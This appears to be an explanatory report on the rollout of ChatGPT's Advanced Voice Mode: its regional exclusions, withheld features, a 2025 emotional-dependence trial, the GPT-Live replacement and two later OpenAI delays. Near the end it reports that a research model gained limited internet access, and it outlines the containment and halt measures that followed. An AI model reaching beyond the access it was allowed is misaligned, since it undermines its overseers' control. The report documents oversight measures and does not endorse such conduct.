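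| Daily access for free users | From 25 February 2025 | Not mentioned | No promise |

The alpha lasted eight weeks. OpenAI still called the release an alpha on 14 September, in the outage notice *Advanced Voice inaccessible to some alpha users* (2024). On 24 September the company began giving the feature to everyone on Plus and on Team, the plan for small businesses. It had allowed a week for the rollout, but Altman announced on 25 September, in a post that Windows Central reproduced, that the rollout had finished early. OpenAI therefore met its fall deadline within days of the season's start on 22 September.

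Altman's post made an exception for places that required "additional external review". These were the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024) suggested that the EU's AI Act was the obstacle, because the voice feature can recognize emotions. OpenAI denied this to TechRadar, which added the denial to *OpenAI’s Advanced Voice mode is unavailable in the EU* (2024). It said that some places require outside reviews before a launch, but did not name the reviewers.

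The AI Act is a weak explanation for the exclusions, because its ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools and didn't apply until February 2025. British subscribers had the feature by 3 October, and Plus subscribers in the other excluded countries got it on 22 October, four weeks after Americans. That extra wait was almost as long as the June delay, and OpenAI had not mentioned the reason for it in June.

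The developer version let other companies build the same kind of spoken conversation into their own apps. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) that the API used the same version of GPT-4o and the same audio safeguards as ChatGPT, and that outside red teamers had found no serious new gaps. But OpenAI limited even developers in its highest usage tier to about 100 simultaneous conversations each, and it didn't lift that limit until February 2025. The limit makes OpenAI's concern about capacity in June more believable, though it doesn't prove a shortage of servers, since companies often restrict a beta.

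Advanced Voice Mode reached ChatGPT's website on 19 November 2024. Video and screen sharing followed in the mobile apps on 12 December, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), nearly seven months after the demonstration. OpenAI excluded the EU, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein from that release and set daily limits on video for every plan.

Free users waited longest for regular access. OpenAI had tried giving them ten minutes a month, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is rolling out exciting new features for all ChatGPT users*. In February 2025 it gave them a daily allowance of a version that ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model it called "more cost effective to serve". This wait was probably due more to cost than to safety, since millions of paying customers had been using the full version for months.

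### What the first subscribers did not get

The alpha could hold a fast spoken conversation, handle interruptions and respond to emotion in the user's voice, but several other features OpenAI had shown in May were missing or restricted.

| Missing or restricted in the alpha | Category | Did OpenAI give this reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Singing | Copyright | Yes |
| Requests for copyrighted content | Copyright | Yes |
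| Requests for violent content | Safety | Yes |
| Any voice other than a preset | Safety (privacy and impersonation) | Yes |
| More than four presets | Probably unfinished work, after the loss of Sky | No |
| Live video and screen sharing | Unfinished work, capacity or both | No |
| Memory and custom instructions | Probably unfinished work | No |
| Access for more than a small group | Testing, perhaps also capacity | Partly: it wanted feedback |

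OpenAI came closest to explaining June's phrase "certain content" when it launched the alpha and said it had added guardrails "to block requests for violent or copyrighted content". Those may well be the refusals it had been working on, although it didn't say when it had built them. It also said in the announcement that it had been working since May on "the safety and quality of voice conversations", again without separating the safety work from the quality work.

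OpenAI listed copyrighted output among the risks in its system card, so by its own account the ban on singing was a safety measure. But a chatbot that sings a famous song mostly harms the song's owner and exposes OpenAI to a lawsuit, so a reader who thinks of AI safety as protecting users or the public might reasonably call the ban legal caution.

OpenAI restricted the model to approved voices as a safeguard, but the small number of voices was not part of that safeguard. There were only four because OpenAI had paused Sky, one of the original five.

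The delay of video is the hardest to explain. Outside testers had used it by late June, so it worked in some form, but OpenAI gave no reason for holding it back. The daily limits OpenAI imposed in December suggest that capacity was part of the problem, but video also raises its own safety questions, such as whether the model should identify a stranger's face.

### What changed by September

With the September release, OpenAI added memory of earlier conversations and custom instructions, which are a user's standing preferences for how ChatGPT should answer. It also added five voices, for a total of nine, improved the accents, and made conversation faster and smoother. The Decoder noted that singing, humming and video were still missing. Users also couldn't search the web by voice or move a typed conversation into the new mode.

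OpenAI advertised only product improvements in that update. It may also have adjusted the safeguards, but it didn't announce any changes to them.

In June OpenAI had said it would expand access "based on what we learn", so the alpha should have produced some lessons. The Japanese site ASCII.jp wrote that OpenAI had made the September additions in response to user feedback, but in the post quoted in the same article, OpenAI said only that it had added them "while you've been patiently waiting". OpenAI published the system card nine days after the alpha began, so it is unlikely to cover the alpha's results. OpenAI's release notes have no entry for the alpha or the September rollout.

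OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the safeguards wrongly ended a call or missed something they should have caught during those eight weeks. The alpha would have been the best source for both figures, because its users were ordinary people in noisy rooms.

### The 2025 trial of voice and emotional dependence

One risk OpenAI had left open in the system card was that people might come to depend emotionally on a voice that sounded human. In March 2025, almost eight months after the alpha began, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomized trial that examined this risk. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

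The trial had 981 participants, who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups in all. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that is compulsive or interferes with daily life.

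People who talked to ChatGPT tended to report less loneliness and less dependence on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. In all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day also tended to be lonelier, depend on it more, and socialize less.

That last result doesn't establish whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people talk to a chatbot more, because participants decided how long to talk beyond a small daily minimum. The researchers chose who got voice and who got text, so the trial can compare the two. But it had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either was better than using no chatbot.

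A companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied ordinary use through automated checks for emotional content in more than three million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An average across all users can easily hide a problem concentrated in such a small group, and a small alpha test can easily miss it.

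Voice did no worse than text overall in the trial, so the results gave no reason to think that OpenAI should have withheld voice mode in 2024 on these grounds. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in July 2024. It released the feature to millions of people and studied its effects afterwards, which is how iterative deployment is meant to work. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the effects might have been.

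### GPT-Live and the end of Advanced Voice Mode

GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default voice on 8 July 2026. It can listen and speak at the same time, and it passes harder questions to a stronger model while it keeps talking.

This time OpenAI began the rollout to free and paid consumer plans on the day of the announcement, and Thurrott reported that it should take a few days. OpenAI had also tested the product more quietly. Willison (2026) had been using a preview on an iPhone for a few weeks. Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces had to wait, but OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, listed them as eligible by November.

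Video was again missing from GPT-Live. OpenAI said it was working to add video and screen sharing "soon", and directed subscribers who wanted those features to Advanced Voice Mode in the meantime. OpenAI plans to retire Advanced Voice Mode on 11 December 2026. Live video and screen sharing will keep using it until GPT-Live can handle them, according to *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026).

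In 2024, Advanced Voice Mode's voice check could only end the conversation. GPT-Live's system can also steer the model towards a safer answer, play a spoken warning or show helpline details, and it ends the call only in higher-risk cases. These milder options let it respond to weaker evidence without ending an innocent user's call, which eases the trade-off OpenAI faced with the original voice classifier.

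OpenAI also used what it had seen people do with Advanced Voice Mode. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published two years after the alpha, describes tests built from real recordings that users had agreed to share. These recordings are much closer to daily life than the clean synthetic speech OpenAI relied on in 2024. The card is also the closest the company has come to publishing what it learned from releasing the older feature.

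GPT-Live-1, the new model, mostly scored higher than Advanced Voice Mode. On a second set of tests, which used synthetic speech and deliberately difficult requests, it scored 98% on self-harm, compared with 72% for Advanced Voice Mode, and 84% on mental health, compared with 57%. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported those figures. But on the tests from real recordings, the score for handling emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

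OpenAI noted that this drop was not statistically significant. But it had built those tests around cases that the old model handled badly, which should have made almost any replacement look better. The drop is therefore a little more worrying than its size suggests, particularly on the one risk that the company had left for later in 2024. OpenAI said it would monitor emotional reliance after the launch and over longer periods.

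The earlier problem of copying a user's voice seems to have become less of a concern. Red teamers began with a version that had no safety training and found that it already followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation, so OpenAI concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It still kept the preset voices and the safeguards against imitation, and on 31 July it added a watermark to help people identify audio made with GPT-Live.

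### Two later delays

OpenAI has since explained other delays in more detail. In 2025 it twice postponed an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Altman first moved the release from June to later in the summer, saying that the research team had found something unexpected. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. The concern was that OpenAI could not take the model back once people had downloaded it; no accident had triggered the decision.

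Altman gave no new date, and OpenAI released the model, called gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The company also published a model card and a paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Its researchers had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. These publications let outsiders see what kind of test OpenAI had wanted to run and how it turned out.

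In the second case, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the changes it had made in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

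OpenAI immediately announced a new date for the voice feature, which it did not do for the open-weight model, and it met that date. But it did not name an incident, as it later did in 2026, or any specific test the feature still had to pass.
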